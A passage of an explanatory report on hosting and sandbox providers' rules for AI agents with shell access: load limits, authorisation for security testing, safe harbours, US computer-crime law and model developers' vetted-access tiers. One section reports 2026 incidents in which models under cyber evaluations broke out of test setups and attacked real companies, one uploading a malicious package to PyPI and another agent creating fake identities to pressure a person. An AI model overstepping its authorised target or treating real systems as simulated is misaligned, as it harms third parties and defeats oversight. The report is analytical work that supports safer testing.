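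The newer rules cover automated decisions that no person reviews. DigitalOcean forbids fully automated decisions about individuals in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare unless the customer provides suitable human oversight and safeguards. OneClickClaw requires "meaningful human oversight" of an agent, especially where its actions could have significant consequences, and says customers should not let it make high-risk decisions, such as those involving financial transactions or legal advice, without human review. A customer who learns that the agent is producing harmful content must correct it immediately.

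Hoody's version is the most detailed. In fields that include law, insurance, lending and hiring, a qualified professional must review the AI's output before anyone applies it to an individual, and the people affected must be told that AI is involved. Hoody applies these duties to an agent's actions as well as its text. Customers who use AI unusually heavily must also keep logs and set limits that let them detect misuse by their own users.

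Similar rules at other providers may not cover an agent with a shell. Tenki forbids customers to rely on AI output without independent human review, but only in the section on its code-reviewing product, so the rule doesn't cover an agent that a customer runs in a Tenki sandbox. Vercel bans any use of its own AI services in areas that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, even with human review. The ban probably doesn't cover a customer's agent that only runs on Vercel's computers. Isorun's *Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a sandbox service, has a section on AI, but most of it concerns weapons, surveillance and harmful content.

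The rules that apply to the invoicing company still leave a large gap. If its agent deleted the customer database while fixing the dates, that would not be a decision about anyone's job or credit. OneClickClaw's wording is broad enough to cover the deletion, but it leaves unclear whether a person should have approved the command beforehand or could have read the log the next morning. A provider would also struggle to check whether anyone had reviewed anything. These duties are therefore likely to matter mostly after something has gone wrong, when the provider asks the customer what oversight there was.

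molab is marimo's online service for running code in notebooks. Its *molab restrictions on use* (2026) allows marimo to stop notebooks that customers control remotely or use for non-interactive jobs. The policy does not mention unattended agents, but one working overnight would probably fall under both restrictions.

### The same ban applied to an agent

A ban affects an agent only through the customer's instructions or technical limits, and a mistake in those can spread quickly. E2B's programme for start-ups allows 100 sandboxes at once. Suppose the invoicing company's agent uses all of them to check old invoices, and each sandbox requests one price per second from the supplier's server. Each sandbox's traffic is unremarkable, but the server receives 6,000 requests a minute and may well collapse. A person would have to prepare deliberately to cause that much traffic, while the agent may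 only have been trying to finish sooner.

Whether this counts as a violation depends on how the provider wrote the ban. DigitalOcean puts overloading under the heading "Intentional Interference" and mentions deliberate attempts, which hardly describes the price checks. A separate item forbids crawling that disrupts the crawled system, and it doesn't mention intent. So the company could break the second rule without breaking the first. E2B's ban on denial-of-service attacks is harder to apply because it concerns misuse of the E2B website, although it extends to systems connected to the site.

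Older policies often treat automation itself as a warning sign. GitHub's general policy bans ["excessive automated bulk activity"](https://docs.github.com) on its servers.

When people did most of the work by hand, GitHub could learn something about a user from a burst of automated activity. Nearly everything an agent does is automated, so GitHub's rule now depends entirely on what counts as "excessive". Pluralsight, a training company that lends out cloud accounts for practice, gives creating ten or more machines at a time as an example of misuse in its *Hands-on Playground and labs abuse protocol*, and an agent can do that with one short script.

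The same command run on 100 machines is easier for a provider to notice than a single odd command on one.

### Where "excessive" begins

Tenki forbids "excessive" use of its machines, Vercel forbids an "undue burden", and DigitalOcean forbids using a "disproportionate share" of a shared system. None of the three policies defines these terms with a number. The vaguest rule is Vercel's ban on any "objectionable purpose", which applies only to customers without an enterprise subscription, the ones least able to pay for legal advice.

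Providers have a reasonable case for vague wording. New abuses are hard to predict, and abusers can stay just under a published threshold. If ten machines trigger an investigation, a miner will start nine on each account. Pluralsight says it withholds the details of its abuse detection to prevent such workarounds, though it publishes several thresholds as examples.

Broadly worded bans can also affect honest customers. Modal bans cryptocurrency mining and "related blockchain related activities", which might include an agent that only tests a blockchain payment program for a client. E2B requires written consent for "third-party applications that interact with" its services. Read strictly, that rule could cover the agent programs that customers use E2B to run.

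More precise rules on processor use make it much clearer to customers what is allowed, but they can also forbid legitimate work. Hoody forbids keeping a processor at or near 100% around the clock, or for most of that time, whatever the purpose. This rules out a legitimate week-long calculation, even on a machine that no other customer uses. Raff would allow the calculation because it lets customers run a processor at 100% for as long as they like, provided the workload is "genuine", but they depend on the company's opinion of what is genuine.

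GitHub weighs the burden on its servers against the benefit to users. For example, it forbids using Actions to distribute files to the public, but it may allow a job of little benefit if the burden is also small. Isorun compares customers with "typical" usage and promises at least seven days' notice before it acts against unusually heavy use. This vague limit does less harm because customers who misjudge it are warned first. Vagueness is harder to defend in marimo's rules, which allow a ban without notice for creating "subjectively problematic" media.

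The invoicing company can tell its agent to start no more than eight sandboxes and enforce that limit in code. It can't do the same with "excessive", so it has to guess a number or ask the provider before the agent starts work. Tenki and Hoody both invite customers to ask. Hoody accepts only a written answer from its support staff as permission, and only for the use the customer asked about.

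## Security research: who authorised the test and what its target is

Written permission matters most in security testing, because the commands alone seldom distinguish a test from an attack. Even an exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw) can serve either purpose. Providers therefore mostly judge security testing by who authorised it and what system the agent targets (the authorisation-and-target test).

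### The test step by step

The providers discussed here don't set the test out as a procedure, but their rules imply one. Before the agent starts, the customer should:

1. Identify the machine that the commands will reach, and find out who controls it. A name is not enough, because it can lead to a different machine than the customer expects.
2. Get permission from whoever controls the machine, if that is not the customer.
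3. Check that the permission covers the method, the dates and every machine involved.
4. Check whether the provider bans the method even when the target's owner agrees.
5. Decide what should make the agent stop, such as a sign that a machine belongs to somebody else.

A test that passes these checks should satisfy the provider's contract, but it may still break the law or the model developer's rules, which can require separate approval for security work.

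### What Harbor Hub, Tenki and AWS allow

Harbor Hub comes closest to this procedure. Inside its sandboxes, customers may run intentionally vulnerable code and set capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Harbor Hub requires "documented authorization" for outside systems that the customer doesn't own.

The same policy also forbids customers to use the service for "port scanning of third parties" and does not mention authorisation. A port scan is often an early step in testing an outside system, so a customer with a client's signed permission could still break this rule. Harbor Hub lists scanning next to spam and "other abusive traffic", which suggests that it meant unwanted scans, but a careful customer would ask Harbor Hub before running one.

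Tenki has a narrower exception, allowing malicious code only for security research that stays "solely within your own isolated environment" and is not directed at Tenki, other users or third parties. Its rule on testing is looser and bans only unauthorised probing and scanning. Read strictly, the two rules let a Tenki customer scan a client's server with the client's permission, but not run an exploit against it, because the exploit would be malicious code directed at a third party. Tenki probably didn't intend this.

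Capy, which runs coding agents on virtual machines, also considers the purpose of the work. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) lets agents run exploit code only in a "lawful, authorized, defensive security context". A company that tests its own invoicing program easily qualifies, but a researcher who measures how well a model can carry out attacks will find it harder to show that the work is defensive, even if the target is a practice machine.

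AWS rents out whole networks of machines, so its rules concern accounts more than sandboxes. Under AWS's support guidance, customers don't need its approval to run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) "against or from" resources in their own account. A customer who uses an AWS machine to test a client's server elsewhere still needs the client's approval, though not AWS's, because AWS's acceptable-use policy forbids violating the security of any network or computer.

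AWS customers can test without approval only on listed services, according to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page. In March 2022, AWS's *Penetration Testing* policy listed its EC2 virtual machines, several database services and Lambda, which runs short pieces of code on request. That version is older than AWS's AgentCore, so a customer who wants to test an agent there would need to check the current list. AWS doesn't let customers run penetration tests on Connect Customer, its contact-centre product, citing the risk of damage.

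Some methods need more than the target owner's permission. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* allows a simulated denial-of-service attack only if an approved testing company runs it against a protected target in the customer's own account. The traffic may not exceed 20 gigabits or 50,000 requests per second, and it may not come from an AWS machine, so an agent with a shell on AWS may not run such a test even against its own customer's website. AWS doesn't explain the rule, but a flood of traffic also burdens network equipment that other customers share, and the website's owner cannot consent on their behalf.

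AWS's *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy* allows stress tests, which send large amounts of traffic to a target that can be expected to handle it. The invoicing company could use 100 sandboxes to check that its server can handle the busiest day of the year. If it kept adding traffic to find out how much would crash the server, AWS would probably call the test a simulated attack.

AWS customers must submit a request form for other simulated attacks, including fake phishing emails, malware tests and exercises in which one team plays the intruder. They also need the form for capture-the-flag events, which Harbor Hub's customers can run without asking. AWS may mean only organised contests, rather than one agent practising on one virtual machine, but it doesn't say so in its guidance.

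### Five cases

Suppose a security firm uses hosted sandboxes to run an agent that looks for weaknesses. The table shows how three providers' rules apply to five jobs.

| Target | Harbor Hub | Tenki | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice server in the same sandbox | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed on listed services; floods restricted |
| Site with a bug bounty | Allowed if the bounty's terms cover the test | Scanning allowed within the terms; exploits doubtful | No AWS approval needed; the bounty's terms apply |
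| Downloaded copy of an open-source package | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed on listed services |
| Third party's server | Needs the owner's documented permission | Needs authorisation; exploits doubtful | Needs the owner's permission |
| Provider's own isolation | Needs written authorisation | Needs prior written authorisation | Closed to ordinary customer tests; safe harbour for good-faith research |

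The practice server is the easiest case because the firm installed it and nobody else uses it. The firm still has to keep the exercise inside the sandbox. If the practice server sends password reminders through a real mail service, for example, an attack on its login page could reach that service.

A bug bounty is a public offer to pay for reports of security flaws. It permits anyone who follows its rules to test the listed systems, so it probably counts as documented authorisation. The firm should save a dated copy, since the site's owner can change the offer. It must also read the exclusions. AWS's own disclosure programme excludes its customers' websites, even though they run on AWS machines, and permanently disqualifies researchers who target them. An agent could easily miss such a boundary, for example by following a link from an online shop to the company that processes the shop's payments,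 whose systems the shop's bounty does not cover.

The agent can search a downloaded copy of an open-source package for flaws without the maintainers' permission, because the licence lets people run and change the code and the copy sits in the firm's own sandbox. The maintainers still control the project's website, and its official releases reach other people's computers through a public registry. If the agent uploaded an altered version to the registry, everyone who installed it would become a target. Harbor Hub's policy forbids taking exploits out of the sandbox for use against systems without authorisation, but the firm may tell the maintainers what it found.

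The firm needs the supplier's permission to test the supplier's server. The invoicing company cannot give that permission, even if it has an account on the server. If the supplier rents the server from AWS, it can permit tests only within its own account, because AWS states that one customer's permission "cannot exceed the bounds" of that customer's accounts and resources.

In the last case, the agent tries to break out of its sandbox. The sandbox's barrier belongs to the provider, so Harbor Hub's permission to exploit targets inside the sandbox doesn't cover breaking out. A firm that wants to test whether a model can escape could build a second sandbox inside the first and make the inner one the target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models, with no internet access and close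 human supervision.

### Proof of authorisation and the limits of scope

Harbor Hub doesn't define "documented authorization", and Capy and Tenki don't say what form their customers' authorisation must take. AWS's rules for vulnerability research are a little more specific. They require "explicit written permission" from AWS or the account's owner before a researcher interacts with someone else's account.

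A signed agreement with the target's owner is the safest proof of authorisation. It should name the testers, the addresses to test, the permitted methods, the dates and a contact who can halt the work. The signer must have the authority to agree to the test, which a junior employee of the supplier may lack. Most providers would probably also accept an email with the same details or the saved terms of a bug bounty.

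Other things can be mistaken for permission. A password allows its holder to use a system for the agreed purpose, which seldom includes attacking it. Publishing an address for reporting flaws invites reports but does not necessarily permit tests. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, recorded that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used the file that gives its security contact to tell AI agents there was "no need to hack us". An agent's statement that it had permission is also poor evidence, because it is usually based only on what somebody wrote in the agent's instructions.

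A test can start with valid permission and still exceed it. Suppose a supplier lets a security firm test its price server from Monday to Friday, without touching real customers' data. The firm exceeds that permission if its agent is still running on Saturday, finds a password and tries it on the supplier's email system, or copies the customer database to prove a flaw. An agreed login test may also flood the server if the agent spreads it over 100 sandboxes.

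Under AWS's rules for good-faith research, a test may go only as far as necessary to demonstrate the problem. Researchers who come across users' data must stop and report it immediately. A person would usually notice customers' names on the screen, but an agent working overnight may have read thousands of records by morning unless someone told it what to look for and when to stop.

### Safe harbours for research on the provider's own systems

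Outside researchers often find flaws that a provider missed, but they may not report them if they fear a lawsuit. Some providers therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against good-faith security research that meets stated conditions.

Under its safe harbour, AWS will not sue or report researchers who follow its policy, even if they bypass technical protections on the applications in scope. If someone else takes legal action, AWS will say that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers must report a potential problem within 72 hours, allow reasonable time for repairs before they publish, and access no more data than they need.

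AWS's support guidance, however, bars customers from carrying out any security assessments of AWS's services. The vulnerability policy says that it overrides any conflicting terms, so a researcher who keeps to the disclosure programme probably has the better argument. AWS also encourages researchers to discuss their methods with its security staff beforehand, which would remove much of the doubt.

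Isorun, the Dutch sandbox company, makes a similar promise. It treats research as "authorised activity" and not as a violation of its policy if researchers test only their own accounts and sandboxes, avoid disrupting the service and allow at least 90 days for repairs. Researchers must also make a good-faith effort to comply with the same policy, which forbids attempts to escape the sandbox. Looking for an escape route therefore seems to break a condition of the safe harbour. The better reading is that the safe harbour overrides the ban, since the promise would otherwise be nearly useless, but Isorun could add a sentence to make this clear.

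Harbor Hub, Tenki and Capy accept reports of flaws but require authorisation before anyone tests their systems. A researcher can report a flaw found by accident, but looking for one without permission breaks the rules even if the resulting report is useful. The requirement gives providers more control over experiments on shared machines, but those that are slow to answer requests will probably learn of fewer flaws.

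These promises bind only the companies that made them. AWS says that it cannot authorise research on third-party infrastructure and that its safe harbour does not bind third parties. If a sandbox company runs on another company's cloud, an escape from the sandbox could reach machines that the sandbox company has no right to open to researchers.

A safe harbour also does little for an ordinary customer whose agent escapes by accident. AWS protects research done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. An agent that escapes while fixing invoice dates is doing none of these, although reporting the escape promptly would probably help the customer when AWS decides what to do.

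### Models under test that entered real companies' systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises with fictional targets, the kind of work that Harbor Hub's policy permits inside the sandbox.

After OpenAI reported on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents of its own. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and found a fourth incident in August. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that all four occurred in exercises built by an outside partner, the testing company Irregular.

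The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the environments connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could search for the hidden text. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target properly, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

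Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model gained access to a security company's database through one of them. Its reasoning repeatedly included the claim that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

An internal research model entered another company's systems but stopped once it concluded that they were real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most of the later trials that Anthropic started from the same point. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

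In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by reading the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

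In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to how they would treat a real company.

Other developers reported similar errors. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had gained internet access through a misconfiguration by Irregular and then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Willison recorded OpenAI's description of an Irregular exercise in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain.

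Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported Google's explanation that Gemini mistook the sites for authorised targets and stopped after determining that they belonged to real companies. Google said that no damage occurred and that it did not consider this misalignment. That may be right, since a tester should stop in that situation. But Anthropic's first account was milder than its second, and Google has published much less evidence than Anthropic. Google had known of the incidents since July and disclosed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

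The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed agents internet access. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action online, including against real people and organisations. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that one agent created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The attempts failed, as far as the institute knows.

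### When the operator or the agent is wrong about the target

Harbor Hub's permission for security exercises would not have covered the attacks on real companies. It applies only to activity "entirely within" the customer's isolated environment, so it would have stopped applying when the first command reached an outside system. Nobody had documented authorisation from the companies, and sincerely believing they were fictional would not have been a substitute. The rule is easy to apply afterwards, but it offered little protection at the time because the people running the tests thought they were following it.

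Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was a real company, but it treated a matching name and a working connection as permission. Mythos 5 kept concluding that the outside world was part of the exercise, so the question of permission mostly didn't arise. Better instructions about authorisation might well have helped Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

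Anthropic's new practices for testing partners address this partly through the wording of prompts. Each prompt should state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, and should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, whereas the claim of no access would then be false and would give a model that reaches a real website a reason to think the site is simulated.

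A model may not follow even clear instructions, so Anthropic also tells partners to check the isolation before every evaluation. Partners should confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents often look for another route when the intended target is offline or the task is impossible. In the invoicing company's case, this could mean checking that the practice copy of its supplier's server is running before giving an agent the supplier's name and telling it to break in.

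The target's address also needs checking shortly before the test, because a permission document can list a cloud address that another company now uses. An agent that tests every address on the list would then attack that company while following its instructions exactly.

An attack can also start from a hosted shell without the customer's knowledge. OpenAI's agent used sandboxes at Modal on its way to Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own isolation had held. The customer had not chosen the target, the model or the agent, but might still be responsible under an attribution clause as broad as zipbox's, which can cover whatever visitors do in a sandbox left open to the public.

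### The contract and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against computer intrusion. According to Lawfare's summary, it prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. It allows both criminal charges and civil lawsuits. Like the providers' policies, it depends heavily on permission, but the person's intent also matters.

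In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using what is learned primarily to make such systems or their users safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners. AWS's definition of good-faith research uses much of the same language.

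Under the same policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for federal charges. This fits the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which limited "exceeding authorised access" to entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user. The police officer in that case had looked up a record for a bribe, but he had not violated the Act because he was allowed to use the database. A customer who breaches an acceptable-use policy therefore hasn't necessarily committed a crime, even when the provider is entitled to close the account.

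Security research can breach a platform's contract even when prosecutors would decline to bring charges. Suppose a researcher uses a Harbor Hub sandbox to enter a bank's server without permission, confirms a flaw, touches no customer data and tells the bank privately. Prosecutors following the 2022 charging policy might well decline to bring charges, because its definition of good faith doesn't require the owner's consent. Harbor Hub could still suspend the researcher, who neither owned the server nor had documented authorisation to test it. If the bank had hired the researcher to run a port scan that Harbor Hub forbade, the researcher would have broken only the contract with Harbor Hub.

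The charging policy also offers limited protection. It is not a defence in court and doesn't prevent civil lawsuits, as Krebs on Security (2022) reported, so the bank could still sue. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries. The department has since archived its announcement, with a general warning that archived information may be outdated, but it has apparently not announced a replacement.

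Courts have begun to consider whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026, in a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from deploying its browser agent to shop on Amazon for Amazon's users. Amazon objected to the agent, although the users wanted it to act for them. The ruling came early in the case and concerned shopping, not security tests, but it supports the cautious view that an account holder's consent may not be enough when the system's owner has refused.

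Intent is the main difficulty in applying the Act to the 2026 incidents. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly have committed a crime, but considers the question more complex when an autonomous agent does it. The testers intended an attack, but believed the target was fictional. The good-faith policy also fits these tests poorly, because their purpose was to measure the model's abilities, not to find or repair flaws in the systems of the company it entered.

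Civil lawsuits would most likely rest on negligence, according to legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The injured company would have to show that the AI developer or tester failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. That is easier to prove now that several developers have reported confusing a fictional company with a real domain, which makes the same mistake much harder to call an unlucky coincidence.

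A breach of contract is usually easier to prove, since the provider doesn't have to show what anyone intended. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, says it may be the "most immediate legal hook" when an agent's activity violates a platform's terms. In the UK institute's case, GitHub reportedly confirmed a violation of its terms, although no agent had escaped from the institute's sandbox.

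## Model developers' rules that also bind the customer

A provider's permission covers only its own rules, and the developer of the agent's model usually has rules about the same commands.

Suppose a security firm rents a physical server from Hoody and reaches its agent's model through Hoody's AI gateway, which passes requests on to model developers. A client has hired the firm to test an online shop, and the agent runs a single command that scans the shop for weaknesses. The scan has to comply with computer-crime law and stay within the client's written permission, which Hoody also requires. The data centre that supplies the server may have its own rules on scanning. The model developer may let the firm test the firm's own systems but require separate approval for client work. Even if the command breaks only the data centre's rules, the data centre could cut off the server.

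### How flow-down clauses work

Platform contracts apply model developers' rules to customers through flow-down clauses, which require the customer to obey another company's rules as well. Harbor Hub forbids customers from using an outside developer's model in ways that violate that developer's usage policies. It specifically bans using the platform to get around a developer's safety systems or access restrictions, so a customer whom a developer has blocked may not use that developer's models through Harbor Hub.

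Capy's clause covers every service a customer connects, including GitHub and the messaging service Slack. A model developer's usage restrictions also apply when the customer uses that developer's model through Capy.

Hoody's policy of 26 November 2026 is the most explicit. It applies three sets of rules together: the law, Hoody's own policy, and the conduct rules of the companies Hoody depends on, such as data centres and model developers. If one of those companies has stricter rules than Hoody, the stricter rules govern the traffic that passes through that company. Hoody doesn't pass on the companies' commercial terms, such as pricing. Customers must find and read the companies' policies themselves, because Hoody can't list all their terms.

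A customer bound by both OpenAI's and Hoody's policies had three new texts to read within a week. OpenAI's latest usage policies took effect on 20 November, and Hoody issued new versions of its own policy on 21 and 26 November.

All three providers tie the restriction to the model in use. Anthropic's rules apply to an agent while it uses Claude, but not to new requests it makes after the customer switches to another developer's model. Some agent programs send easy steps to a cheap model and hard steps to a stronger one. If those models come from different developers, the applicable rules could change many times during a single task.

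A flow-down clause matters most when the customer has no contract with the developer, as can happen when the provider resells access to the model, because the clause may then be the only thing that binds the customer to the developer's rules. A customer that uses its own account with the developer has already accepted those rules, so the clause mainly adds a second penalty. For example, a customer that misuses Claude could lose its Harbor Hub account as well as its Anthropic account.

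Hosting providers seldom see the conversation with the model, so they depend on the model developer to tell them when a customer breaks its rules. Hoody investigates when a developer reports a problem, and will suspend a customer at the developer's request even if it disagrees with the developer's finding.

### An exercise that Harbor Hub allows and Anthropic restricts

In a Harbor Hub sandbox, an independent researcher installs a practice server with a known flaw, then asks an agent that runs on Claude to write an exploit and take over the server. Harbor Hub permits such exercises, but its policy makes the customer responsible for obtaining any authorisation that the model developer requires for safety testing.

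Claude's safeguards may block the request. Anthropic relaxes them for security professionals it has verified, but it offers individuals only the lowest level of access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real but not developing exploits. Even with Harbor Hub's permission, the researcher has no obvious way to get Anthropic's.

Anthropic's restriction applies as long as the agent uses Claude, and Harbor Hub can't waive it. The researcher could write the exploit by hand or use a model whose developer allows the work. Disguising the request to get it past Claude's safeguards would break Harbor Hub's policy too, even though Harbor Hub didn't object to the exploit itself.

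It is less clear that the researcher breaks a rule if Claude writes the exploit without blocking the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is for people whose security work Claude blocks, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a requirement for every tester.

Even verification wouldn't help if the exercise were to flood the practice server until it crashed, because Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks at every level of access. Anthropic might not count a flood that never leaves the sandbox as an attack, but the researcher would have to ask the company.

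The stricter rule also applies when it is the provider's, so Anthropic's approval doesn't lift Harbor Hub's ban on scanning third parties' ports.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for agents

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* explains through examples how the company's general rules apply to agents. Customers may not use agents to install malware, backdoors or monitoring software without authorisation, or to log in to another person's account with their saved password. The password example is relevant to agents with a shell because they often find credentials in configuration files. If the invoicing agent found the supplier's password in an old script instead of guessing it, logging in would still be a violation.

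Anthropic words its ban on exploits more broadly. Agents may not "execute commands that attempt privilege escalation or system exploitation", where privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine than its owner granted. The ban presumably covers only unauthorised attempts, because it appears under a heading about unauthorised access and Anthropic lets approved organisations develop exploits. But the sentence itself has no exception for authorised work, so on its own it would forbid the exercise on the practice server.

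The guidance also forbids surveillance, which includes tracking people's online activities or movements without their knowledge or consent, compiling profiles based on sensitive characteristics, and using facial recognition software. Hosting rules often don't cover this kind of harm. An agent that gathers a former employee's public posts with a few ordinary downloads doesn't attack a computer, send spam or put much load on the provider's machines. Hoody is an exception and has its own long list of banned surveillance practices.

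OpenAI's nearest equivalent is *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (July 2025), which covers only ChatGPT agent, not the agents that customers build on OpenAI's models. It deals with fraud, impersonation, automated share trading and unreviewed decisions about matters such as credit or jobs. It doesn't mention malware or computer break-ins specifically, but it has a general ban on illegal activity. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* index still lists the guidance, under the name of an older product, Operator.

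The more important rules for an agent with a shell are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to all its services. They forbid the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Because of the word "another's", this rule doesn't cover a practice server that the customer owns, so it handles that case better than Anthropic's wording. The policies also ban monitoring or profiling people through their private information without authorisation.

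OpenAI separately bans "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define the term. Harbor Hub's customers often run tasks designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so they may need OpenAI's agreement before running them on its models. The same policies allow model evaluation and benchmarking, so testing how well a model repairs software is surely fine, but testing it with prompts written to defeat its safeguards may not be.

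According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, a revision of 30 September 2026 also requires users of OpenAI's autonomous agents to give clear instructions, set limits and monitor what the agents do. It makes users liable for the agents' transactions. These duties closely resemble those in Cloudways' terms, although OpenAI, unlike Cloudways, also trained the model.

### Wider access for vetted security researchers

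Defenders and intruders may send a model the same request, so safeguards also stop some legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates by August. Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their safeguards for customers they have vetted.

OpenAI announced two tiers for its trusted-access scheme, Daybreak, on 10 August 2026 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers that October.

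| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Main entry conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Proof of identity; a description of the work; for organisations, account security controls |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Evidence of offensive security work; background checks; limits on outgoing network traffic |
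| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Review in collaboration with the US government; proof that Red Team Access is not enough |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | Identity and trust checks; a description of the work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised assessments, controlled vulnerability research | OpenAI's approval of the organisation and its intended use |

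Anthropic's evidence rules for Red Team Access favour established firms. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new company may therefore have to earn a credential or wait until its registration is a year old, even if its testers are excellent.

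The applicant's customers can also count against it. In an earlier October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic said it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers whether anyone could compel the organisation to hand over access.

Organisations with Defense Access must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept static or long-lived keys for this tier. A customer that stores a permanent key in its sandbox template will have to change that setup.

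OpenAI has a similar condition for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. Requests must come from an internet address the customer has registered. If the agent program runs inside a sandbox whose address changes with every session, the requests will probably fail. The customer could avoid this by running the agent program on their own server and using the sandbox only for commands.

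Verified customers still face many limits. Anthropic's approved customers may not use Claude for extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage, and the rest of its usage policy still applies. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Customers get fewer refusals only after they switch Daybreak on, so a company can withhold the wider access from agents that only fix invoices.

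Both companies have separate rules for work done for clients. The firm testing the online shop would need access through one of Anthropic's tiers and a further approval for the service it sells. Under the simplest arrangement, a "managed service", the firm's staff operate Claude and the client receives only reviewed results. OpenAI lets customers test systems they are explicitly authorised to test, but the firm may not give its clients access to Daybreak or build it into a product for them.

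OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which Daybreak customers must accept, comes close to the authorisation-and-target test. It bans customers from compromising an information system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond their authorisation, even with tools that have legitimate uses.

OpenAI's addendum for trusted access requires customers to cover third parties' claims arising from any use of the approved credentials that violates the addendum. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, although some government bodies are exempt from the indemnity. If hidden text in a web page caused an approved agent to attack a stranger's server, the customer could face an unlimited bill, much like a zipbox customer.

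Customers must accept monitoring in exchange for access. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to detect misuse, and by default people review requests that its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models can keep it for internal work. OpenAI's approval doesn't exempt customers from retention either. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that asking for identification and a professional purpose won't prevent all misuse. An approved employee could still misuse the access, as could anyone who steals the employee's credentials.

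Google's counterpart is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). The name suggests that it refuses fewer security requests than the standard version. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page describes how Google monitors the model, but doesn't give the conditions for access or list the work the model allows.

### Which prompts Google logs

Google Cloud divides the models it offers into groups with different rules for logging prompts (the text sent to the model) and responses (the text that comes back).

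| Group | Models | What Google logs | Kept for up to | Who may review it | Exemptions |
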